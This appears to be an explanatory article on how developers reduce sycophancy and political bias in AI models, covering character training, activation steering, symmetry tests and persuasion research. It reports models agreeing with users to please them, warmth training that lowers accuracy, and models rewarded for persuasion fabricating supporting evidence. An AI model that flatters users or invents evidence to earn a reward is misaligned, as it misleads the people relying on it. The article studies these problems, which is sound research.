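Developers can also reward a model for following written principles. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes "character training", in which the company rewards Claude for replies that better match a list of traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could tell whether Claude is conservative or liberal. Developers can revise a written trait more easily than thousands of example answers.

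Principles can also discourage useful corrections. Another of the published traits includes the line "not my place to push humans to challenge their perspectives". That restraint is sensible on abortion, but a model could also apply it to the claim that Obama was born in Kenya. Under the same trait, Claude should present objective data, so it could still correct that claim. A developer could reduce the ambiguity by adding examples of factual corrections that follow the principle and opinionated lectures that break it.

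Anthropic calls the process experimental. It publishes scores for finished models, which also had standing instructions about politics, but doesn't compare models trained with and without the traits. The scores therefore can't show how much the traits contributed.

### Changing the model from the inside

While a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. In activation steering, researchers find the difference between a model's average activations when it disagrees and when it agrees, then add that difference while it writes:

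New activations = old activations + α × (average when disagreeing − average when agreeing)

The number α sets the strength of the change. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested steering on Llama 3 8B by presenting both sides of each topic. For example, one user told the model they preferred cats, and another said they preferred dogs. A model that agrees with both is probably just pleasing them. On matters of taste like this, steering reduced agreement with the two sides by 92% and 75%. But it also reduced agreement with well-established facts, such as that the Earth is round, by 20%. A test that used only false statements would have missed this drop, because the model already rejected nearly all of them.

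Steering can also stop a model from correcting itself. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, steered the small model Qwen3-4B strongly enough that it never abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, but the share of wrong answers it corrected fell from 13.8% to 1.5%. Ma and colleagues found that many of the same internal components drive both abandoning correct answers and correcting wrong ones, which may be why suppressing one often suppresses the other.

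More selective changes may work better. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, disabled a few attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one word to another. This reduced sycophancy substantially and left factual accuracy largely intact. But a different set of heads was involved when a user only asked "Are you sure?", so fixing one kind of sycophancy may not fix another.

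### Room to reconsider

Some of the trade-off between stubbornness and sycophancy may arise because models have to answer too quickly. Lee challenged Qwen3-4B's answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and varied how many tokens (words or pieces of words) it could write before answering again.

| Maximum reply | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
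|---|---|---|---|
| 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |

With more room, the model abandoned somewhat more right answers but corrected far more wrong ones. If it was right at first with probability a, corrects wrong answers at rate c and abandons right ones at rate k, the change in accuracy is:

(1 − a) × c − a × k

This is positive when a is less than c ÷ (c + k), which is 76% for the longer replies. Qwen3-4B started at 66%, so the challenge helped. A model with the same rates that started at 90% would lose about 8 percentage points, because it would have many more right answers to abandon.

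Telling a model to stand firm seems to do less. When Lee told Qwen3-4B to keep its answer unless it had a reason to change it, the model gave way and corrected itself about as often as before. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) found that instructions against sycophancy often reduced agreement with false beliefs, by up to 6.5 points. But when the DeepSeek and Doubao models answered without reasoning first, the instructions also turned about a fifth of their correct answers into uncertain ones. Telling the quiz-maker that Obama's birthplace is unclear would avoid contradicting her needlessly but wouldn't help her.

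### Does a warmer model have to be less accurate?

A correction's tone has little effect on whether people believe it, but training an assistant to sound friendlier can make it less accurate and more sycophantic. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this in the Oxford experiments mentioned earlier, reported in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer without changing their meaning, then fine-tuned five models on the new versions.

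The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. The gap was 11 points when users stated a false belief and 11.9 points when they said they were sad. The warm models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics mostly held up, so a developer who relied on those tests could miss the problem.

Fine-tuning alone can't explain why the warmer models became less accurate, since models trained to sound colder mostly stayed accurate. But the researchers' definition of warmth included "validating language" as well as empathy and informality, and training a model to validate people is close to training it to agree with them. The experiment didn't test these elements separately, so it can't show that every kind of warmth reduces accuracy.

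Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of kind but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. They didn't test either remedy. A training example for the quiz-maker's case could be "That sounds like a lively family. Obama was born in Hawaii, though, so I'd use that as the answer."

### Political symmetry tests

A political symmetry test compares a model's replies to mirrored requests from the left and the right. Anthropic's test has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, including requests for essays, stories, jokes and analysis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two replies in each pair were similarly detailed, helpful and well supported. The table gives the scores from November 2025.

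| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic has a conflict of interest when it uses Claude to grade its own models for even-handedness. In a check on part of the test, GPT-5's verdicts on even-handedness matched Claude's 92% of the time. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that the two graders differed most on Llama 4, where GPT-5 sometimes accepted neutral replies that hadn't done what the user asked. In April 2026 Anthropic was also working with three outside organisations on a broader review.

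OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, worded from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A grader scores each reply from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias, such as giving personal political opinions or amplifying the user's anger. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models, the worst of which scored 0.138. Strongly charged liberal questions made the models less objective than strongly charged conservative ones did. Another kind of bias is dismissing the user's viewpoint, but OpenAI counts it only when it goes beyond factual disagreement, so a plain correction shouldn't raise a model's bias score.

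Independent researchers have studied models' political leanings more. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite three studies from 2024 and 2025 that found a left-wing slant in what models write about American politics. These findings don't contradict the companies' scores, because a model could have such a slant and still help both sides equally well with their essays.

A model that agrees with everyone treats both political sides alike, so a test of equal treatment can't show whether it corrects people when it should. A test also has to allow for false claims being more common on one side. Suppose supporters of two parties each make 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false for the first party and 200 for the second. A model that disputes 90% of false claims and 2% of true ones, whoever makes them, will contradict the first party's supporters 108 times and the second's 196 times. To contradict the second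 party's supporters only 108 times by disputing fewer of their false claims, it would have to leave more than half of those claims undisputed.

Equal treatment should therefore mean correcting equally clear falsehoods at the same rate, and contradicting users needlessly at the same rate. A test could pair the false claims about illegal votes and Russian tampering in 2016, and check whether the model corrects both equally often and equally politely. Someone still has to decide which falsehoods are equally clear, so the list of paired claims should be public.

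### What should developers reward?

User approval is a poor reward because people sometimes prefer agreement to accuracy. Training a model to change people's beliefs can reward fabrication, because an invented statistic can be as persuasive as a real one. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, GPT-4o was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) measured the persuasiveness and accuracy of 19 models, using nearly 77,000 people and 707 political issues. Training for persuasion increased models' persuasiveness by up to 51%, and choosing the right prompt increased it by up to 27%. Both methods worked largely by getting models to fit more factual claims into their replies. Where the methods increased persuasiveness, they also tended to make those claims less accurate.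 A developer who rewarded a model for changing users' beliefs could therefore get an assistant that is more convincing but wrong more often.

A model rewarded only for moving users' beliefs towards the truth could still earn the reward by inventing evidence for a true claim, such as that Obama was born in Hawaii. It is safer to reward what a judge can check in the reply itself, such as whether its claims are true, whether its evidence supports them and whether the correction was needed. Developers can still measure the effect on users' beliefs, without training on the result.

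### Measuring what users believe later

A useful evaluation would follow people through ordinary tasks. Volunteers would first answer several questions about each of a set of true and false claims, including some popular with each party. Over the next few weeks, they would use an assistant for jobs in which those claims naturally come up, such as writing a quiz. Researchers would randomly assign each volunteer either an assistant trained to correct false claims or, in the control group, one that does the same jobs without commenting on the claims.

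Researchers would survey participants about the claims again one week and two months later. The surveys should not come from the assistant, in case people give the answers they think are expected. Researchers would also check the assistant's statements for accuracy and record who stopped using it. At the end, they would give everyone the facts.

The study would have to be fairly large, because one or two sentences of correction may have a small effect. If beliefs have a standard deviation of 3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, researchers would need about 565 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference. They would need about four times as many to detect a quarter-point difference. They would also have to recruit extra people to allow for dropouts.

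The results should be weighted by how often users are right. Suppose that, compared with the control group, the assistant lowers belief in the false claims people mention by 0.6 points and in the true ones by 0.1. If 90% of the claims people mention are true, the average gain in accuracy per claim is 0.1 × 0.6 − 0.9 × 0.1, or −0.03 points, so the assistant has left its users slightly worse informed.
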